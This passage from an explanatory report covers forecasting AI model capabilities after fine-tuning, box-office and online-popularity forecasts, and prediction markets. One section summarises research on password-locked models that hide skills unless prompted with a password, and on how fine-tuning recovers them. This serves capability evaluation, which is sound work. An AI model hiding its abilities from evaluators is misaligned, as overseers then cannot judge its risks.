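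A population's ceiling is also hard to apply to one snapshot. The curve estimates what the best few percent of models reach with a given amount of compute, and a particular snapshot's limit may be higher or lower. Later periods include new base models as well as new ways to fine-tune old ones. In a related analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the ceiling for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Much of that rise may have come from better pre-training of newer models, so the owner of an early 13-billion-parameter model can't expect fine-tuning to raise its score to 94%.

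The same data include 633 models based on Llama 3 8B across the four periods. Plotting their scores by date would show how much people improved on one set of weights.

### Large gains from small training sets

Two projects from early 2025 started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. Both tested their models on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. The simplescaling group reports that its s1 model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, scored 56.7% on the 2024 exam, compared with 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

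For the revised experiments in *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems down to hard ones that even strong models often failed. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they had three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, write solutions to 2,125 problems. They then kept the best solution to each and trained on the 800 highest-ranked problem-solution pairs.

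| Starting model | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 400 | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 800 | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,000 | 69.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 800 | 9.2% |

The last row shows an older model with the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same 800 examples. Qwen2.5 had better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code, and Ye and colleagues argue that the examples worked by demonstrating how to use knowledge from pre-training. The score also depended on model size, with the same examples producing 2.5% on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 68.3% on a 72-billion-parameter version.

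The quality of the examples also made a big difference. The original model averaged 49.9% across all of Ye and colleagues' benchmarks. Training on 800 selected examples raised this to 78.1%, but training on 100,000 examples from an older collection lowered it to 32.3%.

This result wasn't possible when Qwen2.5 came out, because DeepSeek-R1 wasn't released until January 2025. Newer models can therefore raise the eventual capability of older ones by writing training data for them, much as they can by writing scaffolds for them. Part of the gain comes from using more tokens, since the fine-tuned model writes much longer solutions. A forecast for a limit of a few hundred tokens per question would have to assume a smaller gain.

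### Do these gains hold up?

On a 30-question test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found that scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points from run to run, with the largest swings on the smallest tests. Luck can't plausibly explain LIMO's 47-point gain, but it could explain the 6-point difference between 400 and 800 examples.

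Prior exposure to the questions is a more serious concern. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models the beginning of published problems and asked them to write the rest. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed more than half of the problems in MATH-500, a popular test. The study also found strong signs that the Qwen2.5 series had seen AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter model scored only 16.5% on that test before fine-tuning, so it couldn't simply recite the answers. But fine-tuning may have helped it use what it remembered.

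The 2025 exam is a better test because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. LIMO's first version, trained on 817 examples, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 44.6% on AIME 2025, according to GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). On the first half of the 2025 exam, s1 scored 26.7%, or 4 of 15 questions, while its successor s1.1, also trained on 1,000 examples, scored 60.0%. The exams may differ in difficulty, but these results suggest that exposure to the exam questions explains at most part of the gain.

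Small training sets seem to help mainly with problems of medium difficulty. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) sorted the AIME 2024 questions into difficulty levels and found that about 500 to 1,000 worked solutions were enough for a model to get over 90% of the medium ones right. On hard questions, adding examples helped less and less. The fine-tuned models could often find a right answer given several attempts, but were much less consistent than DeepSeek-R1.

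Outsiders can add less when the developer has already done this kind of training, as OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4 would suggest. *CHIMERA* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Training on a new dataset raised its scores on five difficult benchmarks by 1.7 to 9.7 points. Training on three existing datasets, two of which had more than 100,000 examples, made the model worse.

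### Recovering skills that researchers have hidden

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tests fine-tuning on models whose full ability the researchers already knew. These models imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, and the researchers tried to recover the full performance without it.

A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden skill. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, though less reliably. That is a problem for testing very capable models, because people may be unable to write good demonstrations of skills that exceed their own.

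In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden skills harder to recover by disrupting the model's internal activity whenever the password was missing. Prompting could still recover the skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model may therefore miss abilities that someone with the weights could bring out.

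In both studies, the original training was over before researchers trained the models to hide skills. Fine-tuning might have more trouble recovering a skill that a model learned to hide during its original training. The experiments also tested only skills that the models already had, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning can teach new ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to forecast directly what later fine-tuning could add. Its researchers took the role of an attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice exercises that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text.

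Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned model may have slightly raised the best performance available among open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This approach is better suited to forecasting than an ordinary launch test because it estimates C by searching for stronger versions of the model. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most people who would later download the weights. But the estimate covers only the methods and training data available in mid-2025, and better data can appear within months. The data that raised Qwen2.5's AIME score so much came from a model released four months after Qwen2.5.

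The study by Zhang and colleagues offers a partial later check, because its newer models include the gpt-oss family. On most of their six benchmarks, the ceilings they had fitted to older models still held. But none of the six measures hacking or the ability to cause biological harm. A direct check would be to run OpenAI's original tests, with the same tools and budget, on the strongest fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that outsiders have since produced.

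## How are films, songs and videos forecast from early results?

Film studios, cinema owners and websites have long forecast final results from early ones, and they can check their methods against public figures for thousands of films, songs and videos. They usually forecast a total, such as ticket sales or views. Part of that total is already known at the start, so they only need to estimate the rest.

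### The opening-weekend multiplier

The simplest forecast for a film multiplies its opening weekend by a number taken from similar earlier films:

multiplier = final domestic gross / opening-weekend gross

*Predicting movie grosses* (Simonoff and Sparrow, 2000) put the opening weekend at about 25% of a film's domestic gross, which is its ticket sales in the United States and Canada. The total is therefore about 4 times the opening, a multiplier of 4. The Animation Guild (2006), a Hollywood union, gave multipliers from 3 for films that fade quickly to 4.3 for films that last, with animated films towards the top. The biggest openings tend to have lower multipliers. A fan forum's guide, *Explanation of Box Office Terms and Abbreviations*, treats 2.4 to 2.7 as average for films that open above $75 million. For a $100 million opening, a multiplier of 2.4 gives a forecast of $240 million and a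 multiplier of 4 gives $400 million, so the forecast depends heavily on which films are used for comparison.

Big studio films have low multipliers because they open everywhere at once after a large advertising campaign, and most people who want to see them can go immediately. Follows's *How important is the opening week to a movie's total box office?* covers 10,719 films released between 1998 and 2017. Nine out of ten of each year's top 50 films earned the most in their first week, compared with just under half of all films. In an extreme case, *Godzilla Minus Zero* dropped 73% in its second weekend, from about $31 million to $8.3 million (The Numbers, *Weekend Domestic Box Office November 13, 2026*, 2026).

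The multiplier is unreliable when a distributor opens a film in a few cinemas and adds more as word spreads, a strategy called platforming. *Brokeback Mountain* went from five screens to 69 after its record-breaking first weekend, and Observations on Film Art (2006) reports that its takings rose 358% in its second weekend. *Searching for Sugar Man* took 13 weeks to earn half of its final total, according to Follows, while *Gladiator* took three.

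### Adding the number of screens

Simonoff and Sparrow improved on the multiplier by fitting a regression to 311 films from 1998. They worked with logarithms because the totals ranged from $349 to about $216 million. The table shows rough 95% limits on the error in a forecast for a single film.

| Information used | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Before release: genre, age rating, stars, summer release | Factor of 100 |
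| After the first weekend, opening on 10 screens or fewer | Factor of 10 |
| After the first weekend, opening on more than 10 screens | Factor of 2 |

For films with wider openings, the formula used the first weekend's gross, the number of screens and the genre. Among films with the same opening gross, those on ten times as many screens had totals about 75% lower. A film that opens to $5 million on 500 screens earns five times as much per screen as one that needs 2,500 screens to earn the same amount, and it has more room to expand. For the same opening, children's films finished about 30% above average and horror films about 20% below. The presence of star actors was among the best predictors before release, but it did not improve the forecast once the opening was known, presumably because the first weekend's gross already included their fans' tickets.

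The formula explained 96.6% of the variation in log gross, but individual forecasts could still be wrong by a factor of two or more. It predicted that *Godzilla* (1998) would gross $307 million, but the film made $136 million after terrible reviews and word of mouth. It predicted $45 million for *Good Will Hunting*, which made $138 million, helped by Academy Award nominations that came after its wide opening.

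Simonoff and Sparrow also tried their final model, which included Academy Award nominations, on 24 films from early 1999 that they hadn't used to fit it. For 21 of them, the actual total was well inside the predicted range. The other three, including *Shakespeare in Love*, earned more than expected. All three had opened on fewer than 650 screens and later expanded to more.

### Learning from each further week

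Sawhney and Eliashberg (1996), in *A Parsimonious Model for Forecasting Gross Box-Office Revenues of Motion Pictures*, built a model that uses the course of ticket sales as well as their starting level. They divided a moviegoer's delay into the time it takes to decide to see the film and the time it takes to act on the decision, which may be long if no cinema nearby is showing it. If both times follow exponential distributions, with rates λ and γ per week, the share of the eventual audience that has gone by week t is

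F(t) = 1 − (γe^(−λt) − λe^(−γt)) / (γ − λ)

The forecast for takings up to week t is M × F(t), where M is the final gross. When people act almost as soon as they decide, γ is very large and F(t) reduces to 1 − e^(−λt), so weekly takings fall by the same proportion every week from the start. When γ and λ are equal, F(t) becomes 1 − (1 + λt)e^(−λt), and weekly takings can rise before they fall. Sawhney and Eliashberg found that every film they tested fit one of these two patterns or the general one with unequal rates.

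One week of data can't separate M from the rates, because a large film that sells slowly and a small one that sells quickly may have the same first week. In the version with constant decline, two weeks are enough. Suppose a film takes $30 million in its first week and $18 million in its second. Each week brings in 60% as much as the week before, so the total is 30 / (1 − 0.6) = $75 million. If the film had taken $21 million in its second week, the forecast would be $100 million. The weather or a rival film might cause that $3 million difference, which moves the forecast by $25 million. A third week of data helps correct such errors.

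With two or three weeks of data, the model's forecasts were often within 10% of a film's actual cumulative revenue. Much of that revenue has already come in by then, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. A film whose revenue falls 40% a week has earned 78% of its total after three weeks, so an error of 10% of the total is almost half of what remains. Without any sales data for a film, Sawhney and Eliashberg could estimate its scale reasonably well from earlier films, but not the shape of its revenue curve. For films with little data, they proposed starting with estimates from earlier films and combining them with estimates from the film's own revenue.

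*Obsession*, a 2026 horror film that cost less than $1 million to make according to Fortune (2026), shows what the extra weeks are worth. It opened to $17.2 million, and its weekend takings then rose by 39% and 14% before starting to fall. The Numbers' *Obsession (2026)* gives its final domestic gross as $263.5 million, a multiplier of 15.3. Because takings rose at first, the version of the model with equal rates is a natural choice. Choosing M and λ to match the first week and the running total gives these forecasts:

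| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening weekend × 4 | $69 million | −74% |
| Model after two weeks | $183 million | −31% |
| Model after three weeks | $216 million | −18% |
| Model after four weeks | $241 million | −8% |

The film passed the multiplier's forecast on its thirteenth day. Adjusting for genre would have made the forecast even less accurate, since sales of horror films usually fall quickly. Two weeks of rising sales showed that the film was unusual, but the model still underestimated how long it would last.

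### Views and votes online

Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, used an even simpler rule for two websites. They followed 7,146 newly uploaded YouTube videos and about 17,000 stories that had reached the front page of Digg, where users voted for links they liked. On both sites, popularity on day 30 was roughly proportional to early popularity, with random variation that was also proportional to size. In logarithms,

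ln N(later) = ln N(early) + r + noise

N is the number of views or votes, and r is the logarithm of the typical growth factor, which is the same for every item. The noise has an average of zero and roughly follows a normal distribution. This would happen if each item's popularity grew by a random percentage every hour, because the sum of the logarithms of many random growth factors is approximately normally distributed.

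In an invented example, a video has 10,000 early views on a site where the median video's views triple by day 30, so the median forecast is 30,000 views. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural log scale, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 × 0.4 = 0.658 of the median on that scale. Since e^0.658 is about 1.93, dividing and multiplying 30,000 by 1.93 gives a 90% range of about 15,500 to 58,000 views.

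The best single forecast depends on which errors matter most. The mean minimises the squared error in views. Here it is 30,000 × e^(0.4²/2), or about 32,500, which is above the median because a few very popular videos pull it up. Szabo and Huberman instead minimised the squared percentage error, using a different multiplier that gives about 23,600 views here. This forecast is lower because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of the actual figure but too high by any amount.

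Forecasts for Digg stories reached what Szabo and Huberman call 10% accuracy after about two hours, while forecasts for YouTube videos took ten days. The paper's charts use squared relative errors. If the 10% is on that scale, the typical miss was about 32%. The correlation between a Digg story's log votes after five hours and its log votes on day 30 was 0.98. The equivalent correlation for YouTube videos was 0.92 after five days.

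Digg's stories were mostly news and collected nearly all their votes in about a day. People found YouTube videos through search and kept watching them for weeks, so a smaller share of their views came early. Forecasts from early data are therefore most accurate when interest fades quickly. Early counts also depend on the time of day. A story that reached Digg's front page at noon got about 400 votes in two hours, compared with 200 for one that reached it at midnight. Szabo and Huberman therefore measured a story's age in votes cast across the site instead of hours.

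For forecasts made in roughly the first seven hours, Szabo and Huberman excluded the Digg stories, about 11% of the total, that got most of their votes in the first hour and then stalled. This weakens the very early results, because they identified those stories partly by their final vote counts, which nobody would know when making a forecast.

### The Bass model and the missing peak

Products such as televisions sell over years, and their sales often rise for a long time before they fall. Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) explains this pattern by imitation. Some people buy a product on their own initiative, and others buy it because people around them already have it. If m people will eventually buy and N have bought so far, sales in the next period are

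sales = (p + qN/m) × (m − N)

The coefficient p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. At first, each new buyer encourages others and sales grow. Later, sales shrink because few people are left to buy. When q is much larger than p, sales peak shortly before half of the eventual buyers have bought.

The trouble is that early sales contain almost no information about m. Multiplying out the formula gives

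sales = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

While N is small, the last term is tiny, and sales depend only on pm and q − p. Markets of different sizes can have the same values for both. In the invented example below, one product will sell 100,000 units (p = 0.02, q = 0.40) and the other 200,000 (p = 0.01, q = 0.39).

| Period | Sales, market of 100,000 | Sales, market of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
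| 2 | 2,700 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 4,900 | 5,100 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 6,800 |
| 9 | 11,000 | 17,000 |

After four periods, the products' sales differ by about 3%, even though one market is twice the size of the other. That gap is well within ordinary variation from month to month or year to year. The difference becomes obvious only when the smaller product nears its peak, and by then the forecast is much less useful. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) also found that when researchers fit the model to incomplete data, the estimated market size tends to be close to the number of people who have already bought, so the model keeps predicting that growth is about to stop. A common remedy is to take p and q from older products and estimate only m from the new one, which works as long as the older products are similar to it.

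### Signals from before release

Before a film's first weekend, forecasters can measure interest in it directly. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) forecast the opening weekends of 97 films from the number of screens and the number of Yahoo searches the week before. The typical error was 0.69 on the natural-log scale, a factor of about two. Guessing the average for every film gave an error of 1.90, a factor of nearly seven. Prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where players trade shares in films with play money, did only slightly better than the two-variable formula, with an error of 0.65.

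In 2013 Google claimed it could predict a film's opening weekend with 92% accuracy the day before release (Celluloid Junkie, 2013). Its formula used searches, clicks on advertisements, the number of cinemas and whether the film belonged to a franchise. If "accuracy" means the share of variation explained, as it often does for regressions, individual forecasts could still have been far off, as Simonoff and Sparrow's were.

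Wikipedia activity gives an earlier signal. Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész (2013) counted the views, edits and editors of the articles on 312 films released in the United States in 2010. These counts, combined with the number of cinemas showing each film, gave useful forecasts of opening-weekend revenue about a month before release. The forecasts were more accurate for hits than for small films, whose articles few people read or edited.

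The history of a forecast can also contain information that its latest value doesn't. In *Functional Forecasting of Demand Decay Rates using Online Virtual Stock Markets*, Jank, James and Foutz (2008) predicted the weekly takings of 262 films from Hollywood Stock Exchange prices recorded at least ten weeks before release. They used each film's last price, its average price and how much the price had risen or fallen. For the opening week, the typical error was a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.7 when they used only the last price. All the errors grew for later weeks, partly because some films had left cinemas and earned nothing, which counts as a very large error on a log scale.

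In their model, a film whose price rises early and then levels off has a strong opening and a fast decline. A film that reaches the same price through a late surge opens lower but declines more slowly. These patterns come from feeding idealised price curves into the model, so they reflect the 262 films it was fitted to and may not hold for others.

### Heavy tails

Most of these methods use logarithms because film revenues are extremely unequal. De Vany and Walls (1999) studied about 2,000 films in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* and concluded that the most successful ones follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of films that earn more than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite average but infinite variance. The spread measured in a sample therefore never stabilizes, because it jumps with each new record-breaking hit.

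With an α of 1.5, the top 1% of films would earn about 22% of total revenue. Among films that pass $100 million, half would finish below $159 million, but the average would be $300 million. The same ratios hold for films that pass $200 million or $500 million. A forecaster who knows only that a film has reached some high figure therefore can't assume that it has nearly finished earning. De Vany and Walls concluded that stars and budgets can't make success predictable, because a few films dominate the results and nobody can identify them in advance.

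Infinite variance is hard to establish because the estimate depends on a handful of the biggest hits. The growth process that Szabo and Huberman describe produces a lognormal distribution, which is also very unequal but has finite variance. In a sample of a few thousand, it can look similar to a distribution with infinite variance. Both allow for enormous hits, so the practical consequences before release are much the same. But a heavy tail across all films doesn't rule out a good forecast for one film that has already opened. Simonoff and Sparrow's error fell from a factor of 100 to a factor of two after the opening weekend, even though the distribution of revenues across the industry hadn't changed.

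### Music Lab's parallel worlds

A hit happens only once, so ordinary sales data can't show whether it would have been a hit if its first few weeks had gone differently. To test this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In one group, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately.

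The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the group without counts as a measure of its quality. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If quality alone determined success, this number would be close to zero.

Seeing the download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of in a random grid. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

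These results limit forecasts made from a song's quality, but early counts can still be useful, and imitation can make them more informative. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, every final share of red from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, there is a 95% chance that the final share will be between about 61% and 78%. The early draws predict the final share well, even though nothing about the balls themselves explains it.

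In a follow-up with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested how long false popularity lasts. They let download counts build up, then secretly reversed them so that the least popular song seemed the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs gradually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. Early popularity can therefore mislead for a long time, especially about products of middling quality, but large differences in quality eventually show in popularity.

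Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to study political opinion and found a result similar to the one for music. Participants could see whether the Democrats or the Republicans who answered before them in their own world had been more likely to agree with a statement. The party more likely to agree often differed between worlds, depending on the views of the first people to answer.

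### Is there a ceiling?

When a forecast fails, better data might have saved it, or the outcome might have been partly a matter of chance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, separate these explanations by defining the best possible score:

highest R² = 1 − (average variance among identical cases) / (total variance)

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. Cases are "identical" if they look the same on everything a forecaster could know in advance, like the same song in each of Music Lab's eight worlds. If identical cases end differently, no forecast can reach an R² of 1, however much data it uses.

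They then tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using unusually extensive data on the posts, the users who wrote them and those users' past success. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. An unmeasured variable might still improve the predictions, so this doesn't prove that accuracy is limited to that level. But when they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they knew everything, even small errors in estimating a post's quality considerably lowered the limit on accuracy.

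Other work suggests forecasters get most of the available accuracy from a few variables. Goel and colleagues found that the number of screens and the volume of searches predicted film openings nearly as well as a prediction market with thousands of traders. In a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) organised, 160 teams used thousands of survey variables to predict how children's lives would turn out at age 15. The best entries explained at most about 20% of the variation in any outcome and predicted only slightly better than a regression with four variables.

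How accurate a forecast can be depends on when it is made and what it predicts. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied photos that people reshared on Facebook. They waited until a photo had a given number of reshares and then predicted whether that number would eventually double, rather than predicting the photo's final reach from its content. About half of the photos doubled, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Their model was right almost 80% of the time, mainly because it used the speed of the first reshares, and its accuracy improved when it had data on more of them.

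## How accurate are prediction markets on films, and what do markets on AI show?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Traders who think a price is wrong can profit by trading against it. Their trades move the price, so it combines what many people know. Researchers have studied film markets closely because new films open every week and their takings are public.

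### How a price becomes a forecast

On the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX), every new player starts with 2 million Hollywood dollars (H$). A share in a film pays H$1 for every $1 million the film takes at the domestic box office in its first four weekends of wide release. If traders expect a film to take $75 million in that time, its shares should cost about H$75. HSX's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a wide release as one in at least 650 cinemas.

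Shares in the horror film *Scream 7* paid out H$114.56 on 23 March 2026, according to HSX's *Scream 7* page. At one point they had cost H$93.08, which as a forecast was 19% too low. Someone who bought at that price would have made H$21.48 per share before any trading fees, and a short seller would have lost the same amount. HSX also sold a contract on the opening weekend alone, at an early price of H$43.80. The film opened to $64.1 million, according to Fortune's *‘Scream 7’ rides millennial slasher nostalgia to $64.1 million opening* (2026), so that forecast was 32% too low.

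Other markets sell a separate contract for each range of outcomes. The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, paid $1 for the contract whose range contained a film's takings over four weeks and nothing for the rest. Buying a contract at 49 cents makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of a payout is above 49%, so each price serves as a probability. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008), in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, give the prices for *Die Another Day* on the night before it opened, adjusted to add up to $1:

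| Takings over four weeks | Price |
|---|---|
| Up to $90 million | $0.04 |
| $90 million to $100 million | $0.06 |
| $100 million to $110 million | $0.13 |
| $110 million to $120 million | $0.28 |
| Over $120 million | $0.49 |

The normal distribution that best matched these prices gave a single forecast, with a mean of $119.7 million and a standard deviation of $13.1 million. The film took $134.4 million.

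### How far off are the prices?

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other prices. Pennock and colleagues tested this on two play-money sites in *The power of play* (NEC Research Institute, 2001). On the Foresight Exchange, where people bet on questions about science and society, roughly 20% of the events priced near 20% came true. On the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX), award nominees priced at about H$10 won twice as often as those priced at H$5.

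We can learn little about any one price from a market's good calibration. When the study came out, Foresight Exchange prices implied a 77% chance that physicists would confirm the Higgs boson by 2005, a 14% chance of a cure for HIV by 2005 and a 50% chance of a moon base by 2025. None of these happened in time. If the prices were right and the events independent, all three would fail about 10% of the time, so these failures are weak evidence against the market. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Goel and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gave every home team in American football a 58% chance of winning would be well calibrated, because home teams win 58% of games.

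For box-office takings, the size of the error matters more. *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points* (Saunders, 2001) quotes Pennock as finding a 94% correlation between HSX prices and earnings. Errors on individual films can still be large with a correlation that high, as with the box-office formulas in the previous section.

Gruca and colleagues measured the errors for 568 films released between 1999 and 2002. They divided the gap between forecast and result by the average of the two. For opening weekends, the mean error each year was between 0.30 and 0.37. An error of 0.33 means that the larger of the two figures was about 1.4 times the smaller. Accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four years, although poor traders should have lost their play money and, with it, their influence. The researchers suggest that inexperienced newcomers offset this effect, since the number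 of players grew from 350,000 in 1999 to over a million by May 2003.

These opening forecasts came from dividing the share price by 2.9, HSX's standard ratio of four-weekend takings to opening-weekend takings. *Scream 7* took only 1.8 times its opening weekend in four weekends, so dividing by 2.9 would have made the opening forecast much too low even if the share price had exactly matched the four-weekend takings.

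HSX prices also have a consistent bias. In *Internet-based virtual stock markets for business forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2003), HSX forecasts were too high for small films and too low for large ones. *Predicting box office with and without markets* (McKenzie, 2013) found the same bias in forecasts for 141 films from 2007. The bias was larger in the Derby, a game in which players submitted their own estimates. A forecaster with enough past prices can correct for a steady bias of this kind by raising high forecasts and lowering low ones.

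### Does real money make the forecasts better?

Gruca and colleagues tested whether real money makes market forecasts more accurate, since people with money at stake have more reason to look for information and to stay out when they have none. They compared forecasts from IEM, which uses real money, and HSX, which uses play money, for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, using prices from the night before each film opened. The mean error was lower with play money (0.31) than with real money (0.41), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

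Part of the IEM's larger error came from the design of its contracts. Before *Tears of the Sun* opened, traders paid 87 cents for the contract on takings above $60 million, the highest range. The film took $41.4 million. Because so much of the probability was in a range with no upper limit, the fitted normal distribution gave a forecast of about $108 million, which few traders may have believed. The two markets were about equally accurate at predicting which range a film's takings would fall in. Both were right for seven films and both were wrong for seven, while the IEM alone was right for three and HSX alone for two.

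The two markets' errors had a correlation of 0.93, so they mostly made the same mistakes. The traders probably lacked the same information, and stronger incentives wouldn't have supplied it. But this was a weak test of whether real money improves forecasts, because in nine of the markets every trader was a business student trading with $5 or $10 from the organisers. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2003), in *The Effect of Electronic Markets on Forecasts of New Product Success*, also asked students for written forecasts on eight of these films before trading began. Trading made the forecasts less variable, but they were no better than HSX's public prices.

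Court, Gillen and colleagues recruited people from the Australian film industry, who might know more than students, for the field tests in *Two information aggregation mechanisms for predicting the opening weekend box office revenues* (2018). Their main method, Boxoffice Prophecy, worked like betting on horse races. Each participant had an hour to place tokens on ranges of opening-weekend revenue and could see where the others were betting. People who picked the right range shared the pool in proportion to their bets, so a correct bet on a range with few tokens paid well. The share of tokens on each range served as its probability.

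To check the forecasts, the researchers noted where each film's actual revenue fell in its predicted distribution. If the probabilities are right, a tenth of the films should finish in the lowest tenth of their distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. The results matched this pattern almost exactly, except for very small films. Art-house films were harder to forecast, perhaps because few people in the industry know much about a film that opens in a handful of cinemas, which leaves a betting system little information to combine.

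### Does a market beat a simple formula?

Running a market is worth the effort only if it forecasts better than easier methods. Goel and colleagues argue that the advantage is usually too small to matter. In their comparison of 97 film openings, described earlier, HSX's typical error was only 6% smaller than that of a formula using two easily obtained numbers, the counts of screens and web searches. The formula achieved 97% of the market's improvement over guessing the average for every film, and it was slightly better calibrated than the market.

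They found the same in sport. For American football, the betting market's forecasts of the final points difference had a typical error of 13.3 points. A formula based on home advantage and each team's recent results had an error of 13.7, and an online prediction contest had an error of 13.4. In nearly 20,000 baseball games, the market and a similar formula performed equally well to two decimal places.

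For the football games, always assuming the usual home advantage gave an error of 14.5 points. The formula reduced that error by 0.8 points and the market by 1.2. The market's improvement was therefore 50% larger than the formula's, although its total error was only 3% smaller. Most of the remaining error comes from events during the game that nobody can foresee.

Goel and colleagues answer several other objections. To the objection that films and sports are unusually regular, so formulas would do worse in politics, they cite studies in which corrected opinion polls and a simple statistical model predicted election winners better than the Iowa Electronic Markets. They accept that even a small advantage is valuable to a professional gambler, but doubt that a few percentage points would change a company's decision to launch a product. Markets also react faster to news. In 1995, the price of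 a contract on Colin Powell becoming the Republican presidential candidate collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference. Goel and colleagues reply that few decisions need such speed.

McKenzie's results are more favourable to markets. In his sample, HSX and the Derby both beat a simple regression on the films' characteristics. The choice of variables may explain the disagreement, because Goel and colleagues' formula included web searches, which measure public interest directly. Markets can also provide forecasts earlier. HSX often lists a film when it is little more than an idea, while the formula needs the number of screens and the searches from the week before release. A comparison on the eve of release can't show this advantage.

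Asur and Huberman (2010), in *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, report that tweets predicted films' opening-weekend revenue better than HSX prices did. They collected 2.89 million tweets about 24 films and based their predictions on the number of tweets per hour on each of the seven days before release, plus the number of cinemas. These predictors explained 97.3% of the variation in revenue, compared with 96.5% when they used HSX prices instead of tweets.

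That is a very small difference for 24 films, and both figures measure how well the formulas fit the films used to build them. With eight variables and so few films, a formula can fit chance patterns that won't recur. Asur and Huberman also left out films whose titles were hard to search for, such as *2012*. Their study shows that tweet counts can forecast about as well as a market, which supports Goel and colleagues' main point.

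### Film contracts since the 2010 ban

In 2010 two companies tried to start real-money trading in film revenues in the United States. *First box-office futures contract approved for trading* reports that the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), approved contracts on the opening weekend of the heist film *Takers*. Cantor Futures Exchange's *"The Expendables" Domestic Box Office Receipts* (2010) sets out the terms of a rival contract. Congress banned box-office futures in the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, before either film opened.

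Film contracts have since returned on newer exchanges. Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, has offered contracts on films' review scores. FitzGerald (2026), in *A Las Vegas Theater Chain Put $1,000 on Kalshi Against Hollywood*, describes a cinema chain that used the exchange to protect itself against poor results. Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, has contracts that depend directly on box-office revenue. In early December 2026, its prices on Macro Markets gave *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* a 79% chance of being the year's highest-grossing film and *Avengers: Doomsday* 22%. People had traded $1.5 million of the *Spider-Man* contract and $2.6 million of the *Avengers* one.

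Smaller questions attract far less money. Struct's *Will Scream 7 have the best domestic opening weekend in 2026* lists $76,000 of trading by 220 people, and its *Will Ready or Not 2 be the highest grossing movie this weekend* lists $942 by 96 people. None of the accuracy studies above covers these exchanges, and a market with $942 of trading could easily be less accurate than HSX. A few dollars would be enough to move the price, and a trader who knew better could earn very little by moving it back.

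### What do people bet on in AI?

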